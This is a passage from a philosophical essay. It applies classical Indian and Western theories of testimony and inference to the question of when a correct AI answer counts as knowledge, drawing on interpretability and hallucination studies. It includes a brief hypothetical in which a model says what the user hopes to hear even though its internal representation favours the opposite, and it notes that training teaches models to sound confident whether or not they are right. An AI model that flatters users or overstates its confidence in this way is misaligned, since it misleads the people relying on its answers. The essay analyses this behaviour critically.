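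Das can reply that Gangesha discussed the origin of knowledge elsewhere in the *Jewel*, and that his definition there gives no way to exclude a lucky truth. Gangesha may have been inconsistent across a very long book, since the parrot passage is as hard for Das to explain as the definition is for Phillips. A Nyaya philosopher who cares more about explaining what people value in testimony than about saving a definition has good reason to prefer Phillips's verdict, whichever of them is right about the text.

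The two readings apply to different AI cases. If a chatbot is a parrot, its users can usually see that it is one, because they know they are dealing with a machine. On Phillips's reading, a user who regards the system as a mere parrot cannot gain testimonial knowledge from it, though she might still use its output as evidence for an inference. Das's reading applies more typically to an unlabelled web page written by a machine. On that reading, someone who takes the page for a person's work gains knowledge from it if what it says is true.

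### What the followers of Prabhakara thought

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, the followers of Prabhakara held the most generous view, that the speaker's intention is irrelevant. On this view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a parrot, a tape recorder, or a liar who has himself been deceived. The school believed that knowledge is self-certifying, so it did not require the sentence to come from someone who knew.

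This is hard to reconcile with Freschi's report that the school explained all speech outside the Veda by inference. If a hearer learns from an ordinary sentence by inferring what its speaker thinks, a parrot's sentence should teach her nothing, because it expresses no thought for her to infer.

The two accounts may describe different authors or different stages of the argument. On both accounts, a Prabhakara philosopher did not need a knowing speaker behind the Veda. The school's support for learning from machines is less certain, because it depends on which account of ordinary speech is correct.

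### From the hidden parrot to the "stochastic parrot"

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. This description fits Das's hidden parrot well, though it comes from a different tradition and served a different purpose. The paper was warning that readers would find meaning and authority in text that had neither behind it.

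Ghosh's parrot repeats what its trainer taught it, so it will be about as accurate as the trainer. The parrot in Das's example makes new combinations and is right only by chance. A language model can do something like both. It resembles Ghosh's parrot when it reproduces a famous line of verse, and Das's when it invents a page number.

The second bird is out of date as a general account of current models. A device that combined words haphazardly would almost never produce a correct proof several pages long, and current models do. This shows that the process is far from random, but not whether anything inside the model corresponds to knowing that an answer is true.

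Researchers have looked for this directly. One method is to record a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while answering) and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from it whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) reports that probes could often do this, and that the signal was strongest at the words that gave the answer. But a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on another. In some cases the model's internal activity indicated the right answer even though the model kept generating a wrong one.

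In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how often three openly available models ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, first by the probabilities the models gave the answers and then by a probe of their internal activity. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more factual knowledge internally than they expressed.

A successful probe shows that information about correctness is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as how often a topic appeared in training. Orgad's finding that probes fail on new kinds of question strengthens this worry, since a single internal marker of truth should work across all kinds.

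Anthropic researchers tested cause and effect more directly by changing a model's internal activity and observing the effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a pattern of activity for declining to answer was on by default, and recognising a name suppressed it. The model knew of the basketball player Michael Jordan and answered a question about his sport, but it declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity associated with a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

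The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They concluded that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal, although the model lacked the information to answer correctly. So the model represented something closer to "this name is familiar" than to "this statement is true".

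All three studies examined models that are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems. But together they make it hard to maintain that nothing inside a language model ever tracks whether its answers are right. Some of their findings also have counterparts in the classical cases. For example, a model that encodes the right answer but generates a wrong one resembles the man who knows he is holding a shell but calls it silver by a slip of the tongue.

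The reverse can also happen, in a case that resembles the mistaken deceiver. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Monday and says she hopes so. The model's internal activity favours "closed", but it answers "open" because training has rewarded agreeable replies. The museum has just started opening on Mondays, so a false representation and a tendency towards agreeable replies have produced a true answer. Vatsyayana would deny that she knows the museum is open, while Gangesha, on Das's reading, would say that she does.

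### One true sentence and the next

A machine's output can be true in at least three ways. It can be true by chance, like the hidden parrot's sentence. It can come from a reliable process that involves no understanding, as when a speaking clock announces the time. Or it can come from a system that represents the fact and whose answer depends on that representation. The table applies the classical theories to these cases, a modern application that does not appear in the texts.

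| Source of a true sentence | Vatsyayana's verdict | Gangesha's verdict, as Das reads him | Why the next sentence might be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden parrot | No knowledge | Knowledge | Only by chance |
| A speaking clock | Knowledge only if a person who knows the time counts as the speaker | Knowledge | The clock is still working and correctly set |
| A system that represents what it reports | Depends on whether representing a fact counts as knowing it, and on whether steady behaviour can replace a wish to report it | Knowledge | The representation is accurate and still controls the answer |

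On Das's reading, Gangesha gives the same verdict in all three cases because he considers only the sentence and the hearer. The differences that matter for future reliance are all in how the sentence was produced, which this theory leaves out.

A parrot that knows the names of three objects, the words "on" and "under", and the names of three places can form 18 sentences, such as "The cat is on the bed." If each object is in exactly one of the six possible positions, three of the sentences are true, so a sentence the parrot utters at random has a one in six chance of being true. On Das's reading, the hearer gains knowledge if the parrot happens to utter a true sentence, but the chance that its next random sentence will be true is still one in six.

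It would be different if the hearer did not know what was behind the curtain. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be this parrot or a person who is right 95% of the time. If she looks and finds that the cat really is on the bed, she should now be about 85% sure that she is listening to the person, and she has more reason to believe the next sentence. That reason comes from what she has learned about the source, not from Gangesha's verdict on the first sentence, since he would have given the same verdict if the parrot had spoken.

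Someone who reads a correct AI answer is often in the position of this hearer before she looks at the bed. The answer may have given her knowledge in Gangesha's generous sense, but until she checks it, she can't even count it as a success for the system. After checking, she still has to ask which process produced it. Language models don't always belong in the same row of the table, since a single reply can contain a date that the model represents accurately and a reference that is right only by luck.

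## How do Western theories of testimony classify AI answers?

Even when an AI answer is correct, a reader still has to ask what kind of process produced it. Western philosophers who write about AI have mostly approached this by asking whether the answer is testimony, like a neighbour's remark, or something closer to a thermometer reading. Their conclusions depend on how they understand testimony between people, a topic few Western philosophers studied closely before the 1990s.

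Freschi traces the modern Western study of testimony to one collection, Matilal and Chakrabarti's *Knowing from Words* (1994). The editors invited prominent English-speaking philosophers to write on a problem that Indian philosophers had debated for centuries. The collection includes Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility", which later authors treat as a model defence of the demand for evidence. Freschi thinks the book helped establish the Western field but did not start the lasting dialogue its editors wanted, partly because too few Indian texts are accessible to people who don't read Sanskrit.

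### Hume and Fricker ask for evidence

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that people rely on witnesses because they have observed the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, treats this as the classic statement of reductionism, the view that testimony gets its authority from perception, memory and induction. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what other people have told them. Most of the supposed common experience of witnesses consists of other people's reports.

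Fricker makes the hearer's task more manageable by requiring her to show only that this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, not that people in general tell the truth. The hearer does this by looking for the best explanation of the statement. If a friend says she has seen flying saucers, she may be joking or unwell, or she may really have seen them. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she saw.

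The nearest Indian counterparts are Dignaga and the Vaisheshikas, who treated learning from a statement as an inference. Freschi points out that they explained particular statements by particular inferences and never attempted Hume's general argument, so they resemble Fricker more than Hume. Dharmakirti resembles neither, since he did not accept "usual" conformity as enough. The sincerity and competence in Fricker's theory are very close to Vatsyayana's conditions for a trustworthy speaker. But Vatsyayana required the speaker to have these qualities, whereas Fricker requires the hearer to judge whether the speaker has them. Dharmakirti's complaint that nobody can see into another person's mind is therefore a bigger problem for Fricker's theory than for Vatsyayana's.

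DuVall argues that a language model cannot pass Fricker's test. People judge a speaker partly by tone and body language, which a chatbot lacks. They also credit a speaker for staying silent when she doesn't know, but DuVall says developers program models always to respond. The last point is out of date, since models do decline some questions, though not always the ones they should. Tone and body language are also poor evidence of whether a person is honest.

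A user can sometimes explain a chatbot's answer without mentioning sincerity. For example, a chatbot probably gives the answer that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because this fact appears in thousands of textbooks. That is a better reason to believe the answer than most people have for believing a stranger. For an obscure question, the user may have no such explanation, and Fricker's test then gives the result DuVall expects.

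### Reid and Coady trust by default

Thomas Reid, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1764, thought that God had given people matching tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Modern defenders of default trust, such as Coady, usually leave God out. They hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason not to.

DuVall reports an argument for this view from the philosopher Insole. People plainly gain knowledge from testimony, but they cannot generally get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to believe speakers without that confirmation. This resembles Jayanta's argument about patients and students, but it is less persuasive for AI. People managed without chatbots until recently, so we can explain how people know most of what they know without assuming that chatbots give knowledge.

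Kumarila's intrinsic validity is the Indian view closest to Reid's, but Reid's default trust applies to speakers, and he explained its success by their God-given honesty. Kumarila's rule covers every cognition, and he used it to defend a text with no speaker. A chatbot's user is inclined to believe what she reads, as Reid described, but training gives the model only an imperfect substitute for the honesty he relied on. Reid's reasoning therefore doesn't justify her trust, though Kumarila's rule still could, unless she knows of a defect that affects this kind of answer.

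Critics of default trust say it makes people gullible. Its defenders reply that a hearer should stay alert for signs that something is wrong. DuVall thinks a user who knows how a language model works may always have such a sign, because the model chooses each word by probability. But knowing the mechanism isn't by itself a reason for doubt, just as knowing that a friend's memory depends on firing neurons isn't a reason to distrust her. Whether doubt is justified depends on how often the mechanism fails on questions like the user's.

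Nyaya resembles default trust in that a hearer can gain knowledge without first investigating the speaker, but the two differ when the speaker is wrong. Suppose two travellers each ask a different railway employee for their platform. One employee knows the answer, and the other has misread the board. A Western defender of default trust would say that both travellers are justified in believing what they hear, though only one gains knowledge. Nyaya philosophers hold that a source of knowledge never yields a falsehood, so for them only one traveller received testimony. The other received an imitation of it, even though she trusted the employee in good faith.

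The school also separated having knowledge from confirming it, which makes it hard to classify in Western terms. Freschi sorts theories by two questions from Lackey. The first is whether a hearer needs positive reasons to gain knowledge from testimony, and the second is whether testimony reduces to other sources. Reductionists answer yes to both, and their opponents answer no to both. Freschi thinks Nyaya authors would answer yes to the first and no to the second. Their yes to the first seems to contradict Uddyotakara, who allowed a hearer to gain knowledge without knowing that the speaker was trustworthy.

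The contradiction mostly disappears if the hearer can know something without having reasons and needs them only to confirm that she knows it. Western philosophers would call this an externalist view of knowing, meaning that facts the hearer is unaware of can determine whether she knows.

### Lackey puts the statement first

Lackey's case of the creationist biology teacher suggests that people can learn from what a speaker says regardless of what the speaker believes. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, retells another case from the philosopher Peter Graham. An alien called Alan grew up with all the English colour words swapped around, and he unknowingly wears lenses that swap the colours he sees. The sky looks yellow to him, but "blue" is his word for yellow, so he says the sky is blue. His hearers seem able to learn the colour of the sky from him, although he believes it is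 yellow.

Gangesha, as Das reads him, is the nearest Indian match. In his case of the mistaken deceiver, two faults also cancel out to leave a true statement. But the deceiver's faults cancel only once, by luck, while Alan's cancel every time he mentions a colour. Lackey requires the statement to be reliable, so she could accept Alan and reject both the deceiver and the hidden parrot. On this reading, Gangesha counts all three as giving knowledge.

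She also requires the hearer to have some positive reasons and the surroundings to be suitable. In one of her examples, Marvin asks Alfred which town he is in, and Alfred truthfully answers "Smithville". Alfred happens to be the only person there who would not have lied. Lackey denies that Marvin knows where he is. Uddyotakara would apparently say that Marvin does know, because Alfred is trustworthy even though his neighbours are not.

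DuVall compares using a language model to asking for directions in Smithville, and argues that even a correct answer gives the user no justified belief because language models are wrong so often. The comparison depends on which other answers count as neighbours of the one the user receives. If they include everything any model has generated, the user is certainly surrounded by unreliable answers. But a model's mistakes about minor court cases do not make its answer about the boiling point of water correct only by luck. Lackey's condition therefore seems to exclude AI answers to some kinds of question, rather than all AI answers.

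Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, notes that Lackey limits testimony to persons because they have intentions, desires and goals. Without that limit, her theory might cover AI answers, since she does not require speakers to know or believe what they say. One half of her definition even counts an act of communication as testimony if people reasonably take it as conveying information. It isn't obvious why speakers must have goals if they don't have to believe what they say.

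### Moran and taking someone's word

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that testimony is primarily about believing the speaker rather than the statement. A detective may believe a suspect's statement because it fits the fingerprints, without taking the suspect's word for it. But when a woman tells a friend that the shop is shut, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and her assurance gives him a reason different in kind from ordinary evidence. If someone later challenges his belief, he can refer the challenger to her. Moran adds that background conditions determine whether the reason is a good one, since unreliable people also give assurances.

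Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, takes a similar view of the case where the woman is wrong. She is responsible, as a source of knowledge, for her friend's mistake because she invited him to rely on her. A faulty street light could only cause such a mistake.

Nyaya's requirements for a speaker come close to those of this assurance view. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes a related theory by Paul Faulkner, in which a hearer expects the speaker to be honest because the hearer depends on her. Vatsyayana's requirement of compassion plays a similar role. But Vatsyayana was listing what makes a speaker's words a source of knowledge, not what she owes to the person she addresses. His definition doesn't obviously prevent an eavesdropper from learning as much as the person addressed. For Moran, the eavesdropper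 has received no assurance and has only evidence.

Of the Western theories, this one excludes AI answers most firmly. A chatbot can apologise for a mistake, but it has not taken responsibility for anything in any clear sense.

### Testimony, instrument reading or a third kind?

According to Freiman, philosophers refuse to count machines as testifiers because they assume that a testifier has intentions, that others can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and that people can trust it and not merely rely on it. Freiman accepts that machines meet none of these conditions.

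In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls AI answers "fake testimony" because they imitate an intentional act of communication without being one. Her view is less negative than the word "fake" suggests. In earlier work that Freiman quotes, she gives an example in which a hearer finds out that an announcement came from an automated speaking system, and this does not undermine the hearer's basis for believing it.

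Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it. They argue that machines can't assert anything because they can't be held responsible, so their output gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it. Brandom's own example is another parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. People can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the bird has not told them so.

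They add that a chatbot can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument must depend on responsibility and not on the ability to act. They also concede that a person who has watched a machine's output match the facts over time may form beliefs from it if she accepts responsibility for doing so, which is how a careful person uses a thermometer.

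One problem with treating AI answers as instrument readings is that a thermometer gives a number or a level that someone has to interpret, while a chatbot gives complete sentences. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) also observes that people challenge informants and accept their corrections, but nobody does this with a thermometer. It argues that users already treat AI answers as testimony in practice. That describes users' habits correctly, but people also get angry at printers, which are not answerable for what they print, so behaviour alone does not show that a machine is answerable for what it produces.

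Several authors have therefore proposed an intermediate category. Freiman and Boaz Miller suggested "quasi-testimony" for the output of a machine whose designers made it resemble testimony and conform to a similar standard, such as an airport boarding announcement. Álvarez and Espinosa think this category doesn't fit generative AI, because people decided what the airport announcement should say, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a language model will generate.

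They also adapt an argument about sanctions from the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn. People who make false assertions lose credibility, which is bad for them and so gives them a reason to be careful. Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and the system can be sensitive to that, but losing credibility is not bad for the chatbot. This is a real difference, but it can hardly be what makes a statement testimony, since courts have long taken seriously the statements of dying witnesses, who have no reputation left to protect.

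Freiman more recently proposed a separate category called "AI-testimony". The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one, an AI system must generate and deliver it without direct human involvement, and the user must experience it much as they would a person's testimony. For the user to gain knowledge, the proposition must also be true. Freiman's definition does not mention reliability, so a made-up answer that happened to be true would give knowledge if it met the other conditions, just as the hidden parrot's sentence does on Das's reading of Gangesha. Freiman may not have intended this, but the definition needs a further condition to rule it out.

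Most newer papers look for a position between full testimony and none. Leighton (2025) argues that language models are sensitive to the norms of speech but not responsible under them. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a testifier. This inheritance supports the model's answers only if the corrections people made to one another survived text selection and training. Training on text by knowledgeable writers is therefore not enough, because a model may reproduce a claim without the retraction that followed it.

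Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that a language model is not a cooperative speaker because nobody owes it the kind of respect that cooperative speakers are owed. On this view, cooperative speakers respect their partners by caring about getting things right for them, and people owe them respect in return. Even if this argument is right, people can learn from uncooperative speakers, as lawyers do when they cross-examine a hostile witness.

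### What changes with the label?

Suppose a man's boiler stops and displays a fault code. He asks a chatbot, which tells him the code means low water pressure. He could also have checked the pressure gauge or called an engineer. The table shows what the labels seem to imply for his case.

| If the chatbot's answer is | Who answers for an error | May he take it at face value? | Does he need a track record? |
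|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | The speaker | Usually, unless something counts against it | Yes for Hume, no for Reid |
| An instrument reading | The maker, the operator or the man himself | Only after interpreting it | Yes, his own or one he has heard about |
| AI-testimony in Freiman's sense | The people and organisations behind the system | The definition leaves this open | The definition leaves this open |

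Blame for a wrong reply depends on more than whether philosophers call it testimony or a reading. If the boiler's manufacturer runs the chatbot, the manufacturer should answer for the reply in either case. If it is a general chatbot, responsibility is shared among the developer, the writers of the training text and the man who chose to ask it. Freiman leaves the division of responsibility among these "many hands" for future work. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma: either chatbots do not really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to the chatbot itself.

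The label does matter when the man repeats the answer to his neighbour, who has the same boiler. If an engineer had told him, he could refer her to the engineer. Sparrow and Flenady argue that "the machine said so" can at most excuse him, not justify the claim. If he passes the answer on as his own, he is vouching for it.

Whether the boiler's owner may take the chatbot's answer at face value depends mainly on what he knows about the source. Iizuka gives the example of a clock that its owner always sets ten minutes fast. She reads 1:55 and correctly concludes that it is 1:45. She needs the clock to be stable, which means that the relation between what it shows and the facts stays constant. People can treat human speakers the same way. Iizuka imagines a second alien, who has no lenses and speaks ordinary English but sees every colour reversed. He calls the sky yellow, and a researcher who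 knows how he sees colours can work out that it is blue. The boiler's owner may likewise know that his chatbot confuses two models in the same range, and correct for that.

Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by what the user does. A user who accepts the output as it stands treats the system as a testifier, while one who draws a different conclusion from it treats the system as an instrument. This classification suits translation particularly well. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for a technical term in philosophy, but that a specialist could learn the patterns in these errors and correct them.

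A user who takes answers at face value can still filter them, as Iizuka illustrates with a calculation. Suppose a system is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the user can tell true answers from false ones 90% of the time. She will believe 54 of the true answers and 4 of the false ones, so about 93% of what she believes will be true. But if she knows nothing about the subject and has to guess, she will believe 30 true answers and 20 false ones, which is 60% true, the same as the system alone. As with Gangesha's semantic fitness, the filter works best for people who already know something about the subject.

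Calling the answer testimony also doesn't settle whether the man needs evidence of a good record, because Fricker and Reid disagree about that even for engineers. Calling it an instrument reading makes the requirement clearer but not necessarily harder to meet. Iizuka cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that people may assume an instrument is reliable because others have told them so. The man has probably never tested his pressure gauge. He trusts it on the word of whoever made or fitted it, so his use of the instrument depends on testimony.

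In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) concludes that new labels do little to settle when people should rely on AI. Bell suggests reasoning about a system as if it were a human testifier, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. This is sensible advice, but finding those differences takes most of the effort. For example, an engineer who explains a fault code fluently has probably dealt with it before, but a chatbot can explain a nonexistent code just as fluently.

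DuVall's conclusions show that these labels can be a poor guide to whether to believe an AI's answer. DuVall judges that a language model could meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including consistency and a good track record, yet could not be a credible ordinary testifier under any of the main theories. If a system had a proven record on boilers, it would be odd to call it a credible expert on them and still refuse to believe it about a fault code.

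### Would Indian philosophers need a new category?

Indian philosophers sorted knowledge by how a cognition arises. Extending their theories to the boiler case means asking how the man got from the screen to his belief. If he read the sentence, understood it and believed it, his cognition arose from words. If he reasoned that this chatbot is usually right about boilers and so is probably right now, it arose by inference.

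This is close to Iizuka's proposal but divides cases differently. If someone accepts an answer exactly as written because he has inferred that it is true, Iizuka would say that he regards the system as a testifier, while a Nyaya philosopher would say that he has made an inference. The Nyaya division seems more useful here, since an inference needs a sound general premise about the chatbot whether or not he accepts the answer word for word.

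Nyaya philosophers would probably not accept AI-testimony as a new source of knowledge. They refused to count rumour as a separate source, and they explained postulation and non-perception through sources they already recognised. Freiman requires the user to experience the answer much as she would a person's testimony, so for the user the cognition arises as it does in ordinary testimony. Nyaya philosophers would class the answer as either testimony or an imitation of it.

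Whether an AI answer is testimony or pseudo-testimony depends on whether a trustworthy speaker stands behind the words, and here the Indian framework only restates the Western dispute. It still helps, because the Nyaya definition applies to a single statement, whereas Freiman and DuVall ask whether a conversational AI can testify, as if one verdict would cover everything it generates. The man has the manufacturer's testimony if the chatbot has found the boiler's manual and reports it correctly, but pseudo-testimony if it has made up a meaning for the code.

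For the Buddhists, the choice between testimony and instrument matters less, because they treated learning from words as a kind of inference. Dharmakirti thought a person's words are evidence only of what she means to say. If a chatbot means nothing, the man cannot infer even a intended meaning from its answer, and he has to reason directly from the output to the boiler, as he would with the gauge. Water pressure moves the gauge's needle, which is the sort of causal link Dharmakirti wanted between a sign and what it proves. Unless the boiler is connected to the chatbot, nothing inside the boiler helped produce the chatbot's answer.

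## When can one infer that an AI answer is true?

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer like a pressure gauge treats it as a sign from which to infer a fact they cannot see, rather than taking anyone's word for it. The inference depends on the link between the sign and the fact. Classical Indian philosophers worked out in detail what such a link has to be like and how it can fail. Their stock example was inferring fire on a mountain from the sight of smoke.

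### From smoke to fire

From Uddyotakara on, as Das explains, Nyaya philosophers described an inference as a sequence of mental events. A woman looking at a mountain goes through four steps:

1. She sees the sign at the site, which here is smoke on the mountain.
2. She recalls the pervasion (*vyapti*), that wherever there is smoke there is fire. She learned this from kitchens and campfires.
3. She joins the two in one thought: this mountain has smoke, which fire always accompanies.
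4. She concludes that there is fire on the mountain.

The third step is needed because people can know two things without putting them together. Someone who knows that the pharmacy closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday may still set out for it.

Uddyotakara adapted this scheme from Dignaga, who had proposed three tests for a good sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology gives them as follows:

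- The person knows that the sign is present at the site.
- She knows of at least one other case where the sign occurred together with what she wants to prove.
- She knows of no case where the sign occurred without it.

Uddyotakara merged the second and third tests into knowledge of the pervasion, and added the step of joining the two thoughts.

Someone with little experience easily passes the third test because she has had few chances to meet a counterexample. Gangesha admitted that even hundreds of observations cannot guarantee a pervasion. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, is the belief that iron can scratch anything made of earth, which diamonds disprove. He still thought people know many pervasions. They can be wrong about whether a link has exceptions, but a link with a known exception is not a pervasion.

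Dharmakirti classified inferences by how the sign is connected to the conclusion. The connection may be causal, as with smoke and fire, or one of kind, as when being an oak proves being a tree. He also held that a person can infer from not perceiving a pot in front of her that there is none there.

### Five ways a sign can mislead

Nyaya philosophers listed five kinds of pseudo-reason. The names in the table follow Das, and the AI examples are modern.

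| Pseudo-reason | What is wrong | Stock example | Example with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved | The sign is not really at the site | "The lake is on fire, because it is smoky" | "This is true, because a source supports it", when the linked page is about something else |
| Deviating | The sign also occurs where the conclusion is false | "That animal is a cow, because it has horns" | "This is true, because it is well written" |
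| Incompatible | The sign proves the opposite | "Sound is eternal, because it has a beginning" | "This is the latest news, because the model knew it from training" |
| Counterbalanced | An equally strong sign supports the opposite | Two equally good arguments for and against the eternity of sound | Two models with equally good records give different dates |
| Rebutted | Something already known rules out the conclusion | "Fire is cold, because it is a substance, like water" | "'Deepseek' has two Ds, because the model says so" |

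The last AI example is a real case from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DeepSeek", and in ten separate trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one, so anyone who counts the letters has a defeater for the model's answer, however good its record is.

### Mist that looks like smoke

The first row of the table includes the case of the woman who mistakes mist for smoke on a mountain where there happens to be a fire. Her conclusion is true, but the sign she relied on, smoke, was not there, so the early Nyaya philosophers held that such reasoning only resembles inference.

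Vatsyayana discussed similar mistakes when answering a sceptic. One person sees a full river and infers that it has rained upstream, but a dam has raised the water. Another sees ants carrying their eggs and predicts rain, but the ants are moving because something has destroyed their nest. A third hears a peacock's cry, but it is a man imitating one. In each case Vatsyayana blamed the person, not inference itself. A river in flood has features that a dammed river lacks, and the observer should have looked for them.

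On Das's reading, Gangesha counted the woman's lucky conclusion as knowledge. He considered an objection based on his own school's theory of error, which holds that people who see something that isn't there are misplacing something they once saw elsewhere. The smoke she "sees" may be smoke she once saw in a kitchen. If so, the fire she infers is the kitchen fire, which is not on the mountain, and her conclusion is false. Gangesha replied that there is no evidence she has another fire in mind, since she may later recognise the fire on the mountain as the one she inferred.

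He is surely right that her conclusion is true, but calling it knowledge won't help her the next time she sees mist. An AI user is in the same position if she believes a sentence because a link follows it, and the sentence happens to be true but the link leads to an irrelevant page. She needs the habit Vatsyayana recommended, which for her means opening the link.

### "This model is usually right"

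Many people infer that a model's latest answer is right because the model is usually right, but this inference fails in the classical scheme. The site is the answer, the sign is that it came from this model, and the conclusion is that it is true. The inference requires the pervasion that whatever this model answers is true. A single known mistake makes the sign deviating, and every widely used model has made mistakes.

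*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answers on every possible input. If so, no model could supply such a pervasion for all questions. The proof does not establish how rare errors could become, or rule out a model that is always right within some limited field.

The obvious repair is to replace "whatever this model answers is true" with "most of what this model answers is true". This is a large change to the classical theory, in which pervasion admits no exceptions. Dharmakirti would have rejected it, because he thought a speaker's past truthfulness proved nothing about her next statement. People who have to act on probable conclusions still need some version of it, and the classical list of flaws in inference remains useful for finding errors in an estimate of the model's accuracy.

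Here is an example with invented numbers. A model answers 1,000 questions, of which 800 concern familiar matters and 200 concern obscure ones.

| Questions (invented figures) | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Obscure | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

An answer about an obscure village church has a 40% chance of being wrong, but a user who knows only the average will think the chance is 12%. Obscure questions make up a fifth of the total but account for two thirds of the mistakes. The average also depends on who is asking. A local historian who asks obscure questions four times out of five would find the same model right only 67% of the time.

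She may not discover the problem from her own experience, because familiar answers are the easiest to check. If she checks 20 of them, she can expect about 19 to be right. She will then have seen many answers that had the sign and were true, but these don't show how reliable the sign is for unfamiliar answers.

### The hidden condition

She has overlooked what Nyaya philosophers called a hidden condition (*upadhi*), an unnoticed factor on which an apparent pervasion depends. The usual illustration reverses the smoke example. Someone who has only ever seen damp wood burn may think that wherever there is fire there is smoke, without noticing the hidden condition, which is damp fuel.

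According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition requires the condition to be present wherever the thing to be proved is present, and absent from some cases that have the sign. Damp fuel meets this definition when one infers smoke from fire. All smoke comes with damp fuel, but a red-hot iron ball has fire without damp fuel. The iron ball therefore has fire without smoke, so the supposed pervasion fails. Adding damp fuel to the sign repairs the inference, since fire with damp fuel does prove smoke.

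In the invented example, familiarity plays the part of damp fuel. "It came from this model" seemed to be a good sign of truth mainly because most of the questions were familiar. But familiarity doesn't fully fit the classical definition. The model was right about 120 obscure matters, so truth does not require familiarity in the way that smoke requires damp fuel. And even on familiar questions the model is right only 95% of the time, so adding familiarity to the sign doesn't produce a link without exceptions. One can still look for the factor that the good results depended on and check whether it is present this time.

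### Is familiarity the right condition?

Real models tend to make more mistakes about rarely mentioned things. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They measured the error rate as wrong and missing names as a share of all the names on either the true list or the model's list. It exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. They concluded from a multiple-choice version of the task that the models had often stored the right names but failed to retrieve them.

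*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found a strong correlation between how popular a subject is and how much information models have about it. The three models that Zhong and colleagues tested are no longer the best available, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can only learn it from text that states it. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. More generally, they prove that such a model will generate errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. It would make these errors even if the training text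 contained no mistakes.

Models often keep guessing after later training, because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), however, found almost no correlation (about −0.04) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it when matching terms to a standard catalogue. But the study measured how common each concept was in its own dataset, not in the models' training text. People may also write often about a common disease but rarely write down its code.

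In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between scientists who might fit a description. They made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the mistakes to learned associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, which can override a decisive detail in the question.

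Both findings suggest that users should ask whether the particular fact is familiar rather than whether its subject is. Einstein is famous, but the name of his dentist is obscure. An inference from the subject's familiarity to the answer's truth can therefore have a hidden condition too.

### Fluent wording and stated confidence

Fluency is the weakest of the signs people commonly use, and a clear example of a deviating reason, since false answers are usually as well written as true ones. Training can make false answers resemble true ones even more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so models learn to sound confident whether or not they are right.

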